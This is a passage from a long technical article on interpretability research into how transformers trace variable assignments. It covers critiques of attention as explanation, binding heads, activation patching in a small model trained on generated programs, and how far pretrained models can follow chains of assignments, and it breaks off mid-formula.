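The x on line 4 depends on the definition on line 3, but an attention head that matches names will link it to every earlier x. Overall recall does not distinguish this head from one that finds the latest definition, but testing on programs with reassigned variables would.

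### Attention as an explanation

All these scores rest on the assumption that a large attention weight marks information the model uses. Researchers were already debating this in 2019, mostly using text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which estimates how much the output responds to a small change in the word, and the change in output when they removed the word. In recurrent networks, which carry information from word to word, attention weights correlated only weakly with these measures.

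*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how they then altered the weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the output about the same. They found many such alternatives. The argument is that if very different attention maps give the same answer, no single map can be the explanation of that answer.

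Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a milder conclusion by changing the attention weights in trained classifiers and observing the predictions. Larger weights tended to affect the predictions more, but rankings that used gradients often predicted the effect better. They call attention a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the dispute, they argued that these experiments did not rule out attention as an explanation, and they proposed four tests for deciding when it can serve as one. In one test they too found alternative weights, by training a model to produce them, which suggests that attention is not always faithful. Jain and Wallace conceded that a trained attention module might be unlikely to produce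 their adversarial weights.

Finding a second set of attention weights that would have worked does not show that the model ignored the first.

 

Most of the networks in this dispute had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, so the measured correlations do not carry over to transformers. However, one likely cause of the weak correlations also applies to transformers. By the time a recurrent network applies attention, the vector at each word already contains information about its neighbours, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on the word alone. Jain and Wallace found stronger correlations in models without recurrence, which fits this explanation.

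Transformers mix information in a similar way, one layer at a time. Suppose a head in layer 1 of the running example copies the 8 from line 1 to the `b` on line 3, and a head in layer 2 copies it from there directly to the query on line 6. The attention map for layer 2 then has an edge from line 6 to line 3 that is not in the program's dependency graph. The scoring would count this edge as an error, although the 8 reached the query through a line on its reference chain.

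The copied content matters as well. Once W_V and W_O have transformed a vector, the result can be large or small, or can partly cancel what the head copies from elsewhere. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine these factors into one measure. If v[j] is the vector that a head would copy from position j and o[i] is the head's total output at position i, the contribution of j is

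```
c[i, j] = A[i, j] · ( length of v[j] / length of o[i] ) · cos(o[i], v[j])
```

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and -1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions at each position add up to 1, like attention weights, but some can be negative.

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token of a program and 0.2 on the definition of q. Before weighting, the vector from the first token has length 0.1, the vector from the definition has length 1, and they are at right angles. The contributions are about 0.14 and 0.86. A threshold of 0.3 on the attention weights would keep the edge to the first token and drop the edge to the definition, which supplies most of the output.

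The example is realistic. Cunningham and Cirone show heads in Llama-3.1-8B that put much of their attention on the first token, even though that token contributes very little to their output. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) cites earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues, who found that frequent tokens often receive high weights but have short vectors, so they can also contribute little. In code, brackets and equals signs are likely candidates.

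Cunningham and Cirone tested their measure on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest, except the first token and similar tokens, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered, and contribution weights were the best. However, even a contribution weight describes only what enters the residual stream at one layer, which later layers may not use.

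### Heads that link a variable to its definition

Removing a head is a more direct way to find out whether the model needs it. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, did this in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with Python and JavaScript code from existing collections. They first gave each head h in each layer l a binding strength:

```
S[l, h] = average over uses u of ( sum over v in D(u) of A[u, v] )
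```

Here u is a token that uses a variable and D(u) is the set of tokens that define it. If a head puts weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the right definitions for three uses, its binding strength is 0.8. The formula needs no threshold. In both models and both languages, a few heads had high binding strengths and most had low ones.

Zhao and Du then hid one use of a variable in some code, as in `return a + ___`, and had the model fill in the name. They compared the intact model with versions that lacked either the eight strongest binding heads or eight random heads. They also fine-tuned the models in two ways, with ordinary training and with an added penalty on the eight binding heads. The penalty applied whenever a head's weight on the definition was less than 0.2 higher than its weight on a random token. The table gives the scores out of 100.

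| | Llama, Python | Llama, JavaScript | Qwen, Python | Qwen, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5 | 30.4 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| Without the top 8 heads | 26.5 | 27.1 | 85.3 | 82.1 |
| Without 8 random heads | 29.5 | 30.0 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3 | 32.3 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 36.2 | 34.4 | 90.9 | 88.4 |

Removing the binding heads lowered scores by 3.3 to 7.0 points, which was 2.9 to 4.1 points more than removing random heads in every column. For Llama on Python, however, removing random heads lowered the score by 4.0 points, more than half the drop from removing the binding heads. Qwen still scored above 80 without its top eight heads, so it must have other ways to choose a name, perhaps including how plausible the name looks in context. The task also requires only a variable's name, and a head that helps with this may do nothing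 to help find the variable's value.

The penalty improved the scores by 1.9 to 4.0 points, more than twice the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, though the dependency edges may not account for all of the improvement.

A rival method that sharpened attention without specifying which tokens to attend to came within 0.4 to 1.1 points of the same scores. Zhao and Du's training also weighted variable names five times as heavily as other tokens, which could account for part of the difference.

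Their labels are also cruder than a dependency graph. For the fine-tuning data, they treated the first occurrence of each name as its definition and every later one as a use. In the four-line program with the reassigned x, this would train the heads to link line 4 to line 1, even though the value comes from line 3. When they trained on one language and tested on the other, the gains over the original model shrank to between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

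Zhao and Du also have a theory of why such heads appear late in training. Tokens such as `=` and `;` are frequent and easy to predict, so they dominate the early updates. A head that already attends mostly to them gives the variable's definition a tiny weight, and the training signal for that link is proportional to the weight. If the definition's attention score is 5 below that of the punctuation, its weight is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the head barely learns from it. In a small transformer trained on sampled programs, blocking the updates from punctuation made the model learn variables sooner, and adding noise to the updates for variable names delayed it. Zhao and Du used a single random seed for these runs.

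The theory also predicts that heads learn to point to the next variable in a chain before they learn to fetch the value at the end. Once one head has copied information about the next variable to the current position, a later head can use that information to attend directly to the value. The later head's attention map would then show an edge that skips part of the chain, even though the model had followed every hop.

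Researchers have also removed heads while a model is writing code. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) examines how three code models choose between writing real code and leaving a placeholder comment, which depends partly on what they copy from a neighbouring function. Removing the 16 heads with the most attention to that function's body eliminated 28% to 58% of the copying effect, compared with at most 4% for random sets of 16 heads from the same layers. Removing only the top eight eliminated 19% to 26%. Some of the effect passed through three other heads, which wrote the comment. A search for heads that attend to the copied function would have missed these three because they attended to the task description.

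### Graphs of worked steps

A head usually has several functions, so removing it can disturb more than one dependency. Blocking a single link is more precise. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026) does this in a model that writes out its arithmetic in Indonesian. Each intermediate result depends on earlier ones, so the text has a dependency graph even though it is not code.

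The model learned a method that works from left to right. To add 58 and 67, it adds the tens to get 11 and the units to get 15. It then carries the 1, which turns the 11 into 12, and puts the 5 at the end to get 125. In the graph, each node is a span of text that contains one step, and the 12 depends on the 11 and the 15. Lumbantobing and Situngkir define the weight of an edge from span u to a later span v as

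```
w(u, v) = average of A[i, j] over all tokens i in v and j in u
```

To test an edge, they set these attention weights to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted the text of span v. They then did the same with an earlier span that v does not depend on. They call the difference between the two effects the information contrast. It is positive if the model relies more on the span that v depends on in the graph than on the other span.

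The model had 86 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 90,000 worked problems. The test was repeated at several points during training. The contrast was already positive when the model answered fewer than 10% of problems correctly. At that stage it read from the right steps but often made arithmetic errors within them, which carried through to the answer. Accuracy climbed to about 60% as these errors became rarer, and ended above 80%. A model can therefore follow the edges of a dependency graph and still give the wrong value.

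Blocking attention between two spans leaves indirect routes between them. If the model has already copied a value from the earlier span to a position between the two, the later span can still depend on the value through that position. A small effect therefore does not prove that the model does not use the dependency. A large effect shows that the model used information from the earlier span, but not whether that information was the value, its place in the expression or the surrounding text. Activation patching with a single changed value can distinguish these possibilities.

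## Tracing a value through a small model trained on generated programs

Wu and colleagues used activation patching, with a single digit changed, to find where a transformer holds a variable's value while it answers a query. They trained the transformer from scratch only on sampled programs and saved copies throughout training, so they could examine both how the mechanism formed and its final state. Jin and colleagues, who study longer chains in pretrained models, cite this work as a close precedent.

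### The programs and the model

A full program has 16 assignments and a query, which comes to 67 tokens. Line 1 always sets a variable to a digit, because there is no earlier variable. When a later line uses a variable, the generator picks one with probability proportional to the cube of its chain's length. Suppose line 1 is `b = 8` and line 2 is `q = b`. The chain for b has one hop and q's has two, so their weights are 1 and 8. If line 3 uses a variable, it will be q with probability 8/9.

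The cube gives each program several long chains, so a model cannot succeed by relying on the longest one. Wu and colleagues used the same weights to pick the queried variable, then discarded some programs so that queries of one, two, three and four hops were equally common.

In one example program on Variable Scope, line 1 sets a to 5 and line 3 copies a to c, so the answer to a query for c is 5, two hops away. Line 8 sets h to 3, so the answer to a query for h is 3, one hop away. The longest chain runs from o to 7 through seven assignments, so a model that relied on the longest chain would get both wrong. A model that copied the constant on line 1 would get c right and h wrong.

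The cubic rule makes copying from line 1 a better strategy. A chain that starts early has more lines in which to grow, and each extension makes the next one more likely, so the root values of long chains tend to be in the first few lines.

The website also has an example labelled "4-Hop", but its chain, o → k → g → b → a → 8, has five assignments. In the paper, each assignment is a hop, including the assignment of the constant, so this is a five-hop program, longer than any query in the training data. The website's one-hop and two-hop examples do follow the paper's definition.

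Wu and colleagues do not say whether a program can assign the same variable twice. If each variable is assigned only once, a model can find its definition by matching names, without working out which assignment is the latest. The paper's grammar allows reassignment, and the glossary on Variable Scope tells readers tracing a chain to use the most recent assignment. But every program written out in the paper's text and on the website assigns each variable once. If the generator drew 16 names freely from 26 letters, only about one program in 390 would have no repeats (although the website's examples, with their names in alphabetical order, look written by hand). The longest test programs had 25 lines, about as many as 26 names allow without repeats. *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer*, a blog post about a similar experiment, lists the reuse of variables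 among its changes to the original task. So the programs probably contain no reassignments, and the results may not extend to programs that do.

The model has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 numbers at each position, and 37.8 million parameters. It went through 450,000 training programs 15 times, learning to predict each next token, including the answer after the colon. On 49,000 unseen programs, it was right more than 99.9% of the time. To check for memorisation, Wu and colleagues trained another model without 10% of the possible pairings of variables and numbers, and it did about as well.

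### How the model learned

Accuracy rose in two jumps separated by a long plateau. During the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%, little better than guessing among ten digits.

Accuracy then jumped to 56%. It was over 90% when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2, because the model had learned to copy constants from those two lines. At this stage the model did better on longer chains than on shorter ones, because long chains usually start near the top, whereas the answer to a one-hop query can be on any line. We would expect the reverse from a model that traced the chains.

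The last jump raised accuracy from 56% to over 99%, regardless of the chain's length or the answer's position. The paper's text puts the start of this phase at step 34,000, but its figures and Variable Scope put the transition at step 14,000. Training ended at step 105,400. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases at slightly different speeds.

Zhao and Du cite this work as an example of dependencies that models learn late and abruptly. Their theory that punctuation dominates the early updates could apply here, since two of the four tokens on every line are an equals sign and a line break, but they did not test it on this model. Removing such tokens from their own sampled programs let a small transformer leave its plateau substantially earlier. The first-line shortcut may also have prolonged the plateau, because a model that already answers over half of the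 programs correctly learns little else from them.

### How activation patching works

A full program contains the chain z → q → b → 8 from the running example. The counterfactual program has a 5 in place of the 8.

1. Run the model on both programs. Record the original's logits at the colon, and store the counterfactual's residual stream at every position as it enters every layer.
2. Run the original again, replacing the vector at one layer and one position with the stored one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
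3. Record the logits at the colon again.

An earlier method, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022, adds random noise to activations. Patching in stored vectors gives a clearer result, because a successful patch makes the model output a specific digit, while noise might produce any wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues score each patch by how much it raises the logit of the new number:

```
score = (logit of 5 with the patch − logit of 5 without it)
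        / maximum difference
```

Suppose the logit of 5 is normally 1, and the most effective patch raises it to 13. That patch scores 1. Another patch that raises it to 4 scores 0.25, but if the logit of 8 is still 10, the model's answer doesn't change. Results over many programs are therefore reported as a success rate, the share of programs in which the new number becomes the model's top choice.

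A heatmap shows the scores for every layer and token of one program, with blue for patches that make the new number more likely. A full program needs 12 × 67 = 804 patched runs. Some of these scores follow from how a transformer works. Cells before the changed digit are blank because the left-to-right rule makes those vectors the same in both runs. At the input to the first layer, the runs differ only at the changed digit, so patching it there is the same as running the counterfactual program.

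The informative part is how the blue moves from the digit to the colon. When a token farther along turns blue, information about the digit has arrived there. When a token fades in a higher layer, its vector may still contain the information, but the rest of the model no longer depends on getting it from there.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes the method as a way to find which activations are sufficient to flip the answer. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary, since the same value might also reach the colon by another route. Conversely, if two positions both supply the value, replacing only one may not change the answer, so both will look unimportant.

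Each heatmap covers a single program, and averaging them would make little sense because a three-hop chain can occupy different lines in each program. Wu and colleagues therefore used the dependency graph to choose which tokens to patch. For each test program, they followed the chain from the queried variable to the root value and patched the token to the right of the equals sign on each of its lines, along with the last two tokens of the query. They numbered the lines starting from the constant, so in this chain the `8` is at depth 1, the `b` in `q = b` is at depth 2, and the `q` in `z = q` is at depth 3.

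This makes thousands of programs comparable, but the averages cover only the positions that the graph supplies. If the model sent a value through a line break or a distractor line, only the heatmaps of single programs could show it.

### Following the value from line to line

When the answer is below line 2, the value generally moves forward along the chain one assignment at a time. The table, based on Wu and colleagues' account of the layers involved, shows where patches matter for the three-hop chain.

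| Token | Role | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| `8` in `b = 8` | Depth 1 | about 6 |
| `b` in `q = b` | Depth 2 | 7–8 |
| `q` in `z = q` | Depth 3 | 8–9 |
| `z` in `#z:` | Queried variable | 10 |
| `:` | Output position | 11 |

For these programs, the model therefore carries the value forward to the query rather than tracing back from it. Each edge of the dependency graph corresponds to a movement of information in the opposite direction to its arrow. The model must also carry values along chains that turn out to be distractors, because the query comes last and the model's computation on earlier lines cannot depend on which variable the query names.

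Wu and colleagues patched one head's output at a time to find the heads responsible. Head 6.5 (layer 6, head 5) matters most for the first hop, with some help from 7.7. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 matter most for the second and third hops, and 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 pass the value to the colon. Head 8.3 serves both the second and third hops. A model with a separate procedure for each hop would not need to share a head between them, so this overlap suggests that the model represents a partly resolved variable in much the same way wherever it is in a chain.

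In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found the other route, where a value stays at its own position until the final position copies it. They studied a transformer with two layers and one head in each. Its input assigns numbers to variables and ends with a sum to compute modulo 59, so after `b = 17` the model might have to compute b + 19, which is 36. In layer 1, each assigned number's position attends to the name before it and stores that name, and the final position attends to the two terms of the sum. In layer 2, the final position attends to the numbers whose stored names match those terms and copies them. The MLP then adds them. When Exoo and colleagues ran this last part of the circuit by itself on every pair of numbers, it gave the right sum 99.94% of the time.

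Every variable in that task is one hop from its value, so the value can stay on its own line until the end. The model also has only two layers, too few to carry a value along a chain of several assignments and then to the query. Both experiments use the same kind of dependency graph, but the task and the model's depth affect how the model uses it.

### Separate directions for names and numbers

To follow `q = b`, the model has to find the line that defines b and then copy the value from it. Each line's vector therefore needs to contain both a name to search by and a number to copy. Wu and colleagues looked for both in the vectors at the right-hand tokens, at the input to layer 6.

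They first reduced the 512 numbers in each vector to 256 principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then trained two linear classifiers, one to predict the number on the line and one to predict the variable the line defines. A penalty in training pushed most of the classifiers' weights to zero, which left 10 components for numbers and 26 for names. These happen to match the numbers of distinct digits and letters in the programs.

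A classifier shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Variable Scope swapped just these components between an original program and a counterfactual one, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. Swapping the number components had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name components did in 87.08%. According to the paper, a successful number swap changes the value the model outputs, and a successful name swap changes which variable it looks up.

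Swapping part of a vector is riskier than swapping all of it, because the result may be a combination that never occurs in a normal run, and it could change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use. This is less of a worry for numbers, because replacing the whole vector at the same tokens also changes the answer. Wu and colleagues report no equivalent check for names.

They describe the residual stream as an addressable memory, with names as addresses and numbers as contents. The swaps fit that description quite well. But the glossary on Variable Scope distinguishes memory that follows pointers, which it treats as more powerful, from "direct copy", in which each variable gets its own copy of the value. The model copies the value 8 from line to line. It finds each source by name but then stores mostly the number, at least on chains of up to three hops.

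### Where the model departs from the graph

The model still uses the first-line shortcut at the end of training. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two, three or four hops, the model copies the number to the colon in the first layer. Patching the colon as it enters layer 2 changes the answer in over 80% of programs with the answer on line 1, and this stays true through the rest of training. When the chain has one hop and the answer is on line 1, the model seems to use both routes.

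In the running example, the 8 is on line 1. In a full-length program that began the same way, the dependency graph would lead to the right answer but misrepresent how the model found it, because the main route would not include the edges z → q and q → b.

The model uses the general mechanism when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built this mechanism on top of the shortcut instead of replacing it. This contradicts the usual account of grokking, in which a network suddenly switches to a general solution and discards its earlier shortcuts. Their conclusion seems right for line 1, but the line-2 shortcut faded during training.

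In chains of four hops, patches work at depths 1 and 2, but Wu and colleagues find no signal beyond that, although the model still answers correctly. They also found that effects at greater depths appeared later in training and were weaker, which they attribute to the difficulty of longer chains. This does not fully explain the pattern, because the model has almost no difficulty with four-hop queries by the end of training.

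Because of the left-to-right rule, the vector on the third line of a chain cannot depend on whether the query asks for that line's variable or for one defined later. So if the value reaches the third line in three-hop programs, it should reach it in four-hop programs too. More likely, the model has the value there but gets it from somewhere else, perhaps directly from the second line, or from several places at once so that no single patch is enough. Patching pairs of positions could help settle this, as could the formal tests of a graph that researchers have developed for other models.

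Wu and colleagues also asked whether the model keeps a running record of all the variables. They trained linear probes on the line break at the end of each assignment to predict the value of every variable assigned so far. Probes on layer 6, the best layer, predicted the right value for 30.87% of assigned variables and the complete program state in only 8.90% of cases. Even the 8.90% may overstate how well the model tracks the complete state, because after line 1 that state is a single variable. If all 16 line breaks counted equally, a probe that succeeded only after line 1 would score 6.25%.

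They suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. This can't be literally true of the lines before the query, because the query determines which bindings are needed. A simpler reading is that each line's vector holds that line's name and value, and no vector holds them all. A fairer test would probe the right-hand tokens on each line for that line's variable only. The classifiers that found the name and number components did something close to this, and they succeeded.

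### Checking a program in Variable Scope

On Variable Scope, a reader can count the hops in a program's graph in the Program Graph Visualizer, then open Attention Heads Patching to see which heads matter for chains of that length. A reader who trusted the label on the mislabelled example would mistakenly compare a five-hop chain with the results for four hops.

The graph also shows on which line the chain ends, which helps in reading the Logit Analysis view. That view plots the model's scores across the 12 layers, with the correct answer in green and the constant on line 1 in red. If the chain ends on line 1, both are the same digit, so the plot can't be used to distinguish the shortcut from the general mechanism. If it ends elsewhere, the reader can compare the two digits' scores and see in which layer the correct one moves ahead.

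In the Subspace Visualization, the vectors for digits and for variable names start out mixed together and form separate clusters during training. These clusters correspond to the two kinds of node in the site's graphs, constants and variables. The visualization reduces many dimensions to two, so the distances in it mean little. The swaps are much better evidence that the model uses the separation.

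Other views cover the course of training. One is a grid of test programs and training checkpoints that shows the model's prediction for each pair. Clicking on a cell copies the program, so a reader can pick one that the model solved only late in training and look at its graph. The website recommends comparing the hardest programs with the easiest. Programs that the model solved during the plateau should mostly have their answers on the first two lines, which is easy to check in the graph.

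### Longer programs and longer chains

All the training programs had 16 assignments, but Wu and colleagues also tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17.

The rule that breaks is the easiest one, copying the first constant. The cause may be the model's position encoding, which is based on the distance between tokens. In every training program, the constant on line 1 is exactly 64 tokens before the colon, but in a program with ten assignments it is only 40 tokens before. A head that had learned to look about 64 tokens back would miss it. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the narrow range of lengths at which the shortcut works. The general mechanism also fails on these programs, perhaps because it was seldom needed during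 training when the answer was on line 1.

The other test used chains of up to 13 hops, more than three times the longest in training. Accuracy again stayed high unless the answer was in the first line or two, and it fell faster with chain length when the answer was on line 1. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic mechanism that does not depend on the number of hops.

The result is hard to explain if a value moves one assignment per layer. On a chain of 13 hops, the value would need 12 moves from the constant to the last line and at least one more to reach the colon. The model has 12 layers, and patching suggests that the general mechanism uses only about half of them. Either the model can skip hops, or these programs are easier than they look. If they also had 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain that starts below line 2 must start on line 3 or 4, which leaves only three lines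 for distractors. A model could do well on such programs by choosing among very few constants.

A transformer can skip hops. *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer* describes how small models learn to do it. For all lines at the same time, the model looks up each line's parent and copies whatever it has computed there so far. The table shows an idealised version for a chain of five assignments.

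| Line | At first | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `b = 8` | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| `q = b` | b | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| `z = q` | q | b | 8 | 8 |
| `w = z` | z | q | 8 | 8 |
| `k = w` | w | z | b | 8 |

After one step, z's line refers to b, two hops back, instead of q. The next step adds two more hops and the one after that adds four, so the reach doubles each time. Thirteen hops would take four steps.

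The models in the post had two to five layers, and their programs had 150 assignments in four interleaved chains. Unlike in Wu and colleagues' training, the model had to give the value at every variable, which rewards it for resolving all the lines at once. Among the models with two heads per layer, the two-layer model began to fail after 2 hops, the three-layer model after 4, the four-layer model after roughly 10, and the five-layer model in the low 20s. Overall accuracy rose from 34.7% with two layers to 97.7% with five. These are single runs that stopped after about eight days, and some of the one-head models had not finished learning, so the exact figures matter less than how performance changes with depth. The five-layer model also used a trick for assignments that directly follow each other in a chain, which let it follow more hops than doubling alone would.

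Nobody has shown that Wu and colleagues' model does this, but it would account for the missing signal in four-hop programs. In the table, after one step, w's line contains the name q, and q's line already contains 8. If the query picked up the name q from w's line, it could fetch the 8 directly from q's line. The value would then bypass the third and fourth lines of the chain. Patching the root value tracks only the number, so it would show no signal on either line. Patching a changed name instead of a changed number would test for this.

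## How pretrained models follow chains of assignments

Pretrained models learn from ordinary text and code, while the small model was trained on hundreds of thousands of sampled programs, so the two may handle a reference chain quite differently. Researchers first studied binding in pretrained models, the simpler problem of how a model connects one name to one value. They did not trace long chains in detail until 2026. The assignment programs in those experiments are randomly sampled, and many of the binding experiments use English sentences with a similar structure.

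### Binding one name to one value

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch a variable's value. They gave the model short problems that set x and y to two-digit numbers and then added or subtracted them. Among the model's 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks, they searched for a set that fetches x. Replacing the set's outputs with those from a run with a different x should change the answer to match the new x, but replacing them with those from a run with a different operation should leave the answer unchanged, because fetching x does not depend on the operation.

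The search returned nine attention heads and one MLP block. On new problems, this set met the first condition 84% of the time and the second 82%. The set did about as well with multiplication, which the search had not included. When Davies and colleagues dropped the second condition, the search returned late MLP blocks that met the first 93% of the time and the second only 11%. Those blocks probably write the final result, so a search that changes only the variable's value can find the wrong components.

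These patches show which components fetch the value of x, but not how the model matches x to its number. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that the model marks matching items with labels called binding IDs. Suppose a prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model adds one pair of vectors to "Alice" and "France" and another pair to "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose label matches Bob's.

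A test of this in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters used the estimated difference between the first and second labels to exchange the labels on the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, so the model now assigned each person the other's city. Exchanging the labels on both the people and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

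Work from 2025 and 2026 complicated this account in two ways, the first of which concerns longer lists. Earlier researchers had found that models retrieve an item by its position in the list, for instance as part of the second pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the start and end but explained only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the models relied more on the queried word or on a direct pointer to the answer. Results from two or three bindings may therefore not carry over to a program with dozens of assignments, because many of its lines are in the middle.

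The second concerns changes of state, the English counterpart of reassignment. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, told models what three boxes contained, swapped the contents of two boxes, and asked about one of them. Their patches suggest that the models keep the original bindings when they read the swap and apply it only when they reach the question. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of the same size.

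Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found something similar with seven boxes and several operations. At the last token, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B could tell whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, but probes for the location of every object were less than 30% accurate. The model gathers information about the queried box when it reaches the query, and does so in parallel rather than one operation at a time. It handles removal by suppressing the removed object whichever box the question is about, which causes some of its errors.

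Those operations name their objects, so the model can find the answer without following one reference to another. In a chain such as `D = B`, `B = K`, the model has to follow the references from `D` to `B` to `K`.

### How far base models can follow a chain

Jin and colleagues tested chains with programs like this one, which has two chains of three lines.

```
K = apple
M = river
B = K
T = M
D = B
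R = T
print(D)
Output:
```

The answer is "apple". Each line is one assignment, so a chain of three lines has three hops. All the chains in a program are equally long, so a model can't use the shortcut of picking the longest one. This example uses level order, in which the first lines of all chains come first, then the second lines, and so on, with the lines shuffled within each level. In interleaved order, the generator merges the chains at random.

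The experiments use three measures.

- Choice accuracy is how often the correct root value gets a higher logit than the root values of the other chains. With three chains, guessing gives 33%.
- Exact accuracy is how often the correct root value gets the highest logit of any token in the vocabulary.
- Reach is the longest chain the model follows with at least 80% accuracy, interpolated between tested lengths.

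Qwen3-8B, for example, has a choice accuracy of 83.5% at three lines and 54% at four. A straight line between these points crosses 80% at 3.1 lines, so the model's reach is 3.1.

The table gives choice accuracy in percent for six of the thirteen models, on programs with three chains.

| Model | 1 line | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98 | 50 | 41 | 29 | 30 | 36 | 1.4 |
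| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 81 | 49 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 2.0 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 100 | 99 | 68 | 43 | 39 | 34 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 98 | 83.5 | 54 | 41.5 | 32 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 94 | 94 | 69 | 48 | 34 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 69 | 46 | 36 | 3.6 |

These are base models, which have not been trained further to act as assistants. They had to give the answer as the next token, without writing any steps, so the scores don't measure how well a current assistant traces variables when it can reason in text first.

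Across thirteen models, reach ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. Larger models within a family did somewhat better. Extra layers alone did not help much, since OLMo-3-32B has twice as many layers as OLMo-3-7B and both reached about 2.6 lines. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion parameters, reached 4.0.

Models can need a lot of training to follow even two hops. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models trained on a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, followed by three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and then asked for a year. No model design reliably beat guessing, although transformers with 8 billion parameters answered about half the questions correctly when the prompt contained no other text. Every model scored at least 99% when asked for a year that the prompt stated directly.

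Chains may be harder for pretrained models to follow in code than in English. Zhao and Du tracked Pythia-1.4B through its training and found that attention from each item to its predecessor formed later and more weakly in chains of assignments than in chains of sentences such as "The Alpha is the Bravo". They attribute the difference to punctuation and to the smaller amount of code in the training data.

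### The relay and where it stops

To find out why the models stop so early, Jin and colleagues changed either a root value or one pointer, their term for a variable on the right of an assignment. They then restored the original vectors one layer and position at a time to see which brought back the original answer. They also trained linear probes on the vector at each pointer to predict which chain its line belongs to. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the computation has three overlapping stages.

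1. The program's lines pass on which chain they belong to. Jin and colleagues call this the relay. A probe can identify the chain of line 2 at its pointer from the start, that of line 3 from layer 9, and that of line 4 from layer 17. Later layers add no further line.
2. The query follows the pointers that remain, nearest first. It can resolve one or two of them, mostly in layers 13 to 22.
3. Near layer 32, the last position copies the root value.

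Suppose the chain above continues with `F = D` and `H = F`, and the query is for the value of H. The relay has reached line 4, `F = D`, so the vector at that line contains some information about which chain the line belongs to. Starting from the query, the model has to follow only one pointer, from H to F, before its late layers can retrieve "apple". If the chain is a few lines longer, the model runs out of layers that follow pointers before it reaches a line whose chain it has identified.

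In Qwen3-8B, the root value stays on its own line until the last stage. It moves to the query at almost the same layer whether the chain has one line or four. In Wu, Geiger and Millière's small trained model, the value mostly moved from line to line. Both models pass information along the edges of the dependency graph, but in Qwen3-8B that information is about where to find the value. A patching experiment that changed only the root value would not detect this.

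Blocking the query's attention to the pointer lines confirms the order of the last two stages. With three chains of two lines, Qwen3-8B scored 99% without blocking. Its accuracy fell to 98% with blocking in the layers between the second and third stages, to 76% with blocking in the layers where the query normally follows pointers, and to 39%, close to chance, with blocking in those layers and all earlier ones.

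The second stage also helps explain why deeper models do little better. In models with 16 to 64 layers, the effect of the queried line's pointer at its own position fades over about seven layers, regardless of the model's depth. The remaining layers still have some effect, but they don't extend the chain.

The relay's length is somewhat uncertain because a line counts as readable if the probe is right 75% of the time with two chains, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. This threshold may be why line 4 counts as readable even though Qwen3-8B answers barely half of the four-line questions correctly. The traces of five-line chains include only programs that the model answered correctly, so they don't show what happens when it fails.

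### A small edit that extends the relay

The frozen model's failure does not mean that its layers are unable to follow longer chains. Jin and colleagues left every weight in Qwen3-8B unchanged and added one small trained operation at the input to layer 14. It is a form of LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a common way to adapt a model cheaply. It changes the vector h at each position to

```
h_new = s · h + B · (A · h)
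```

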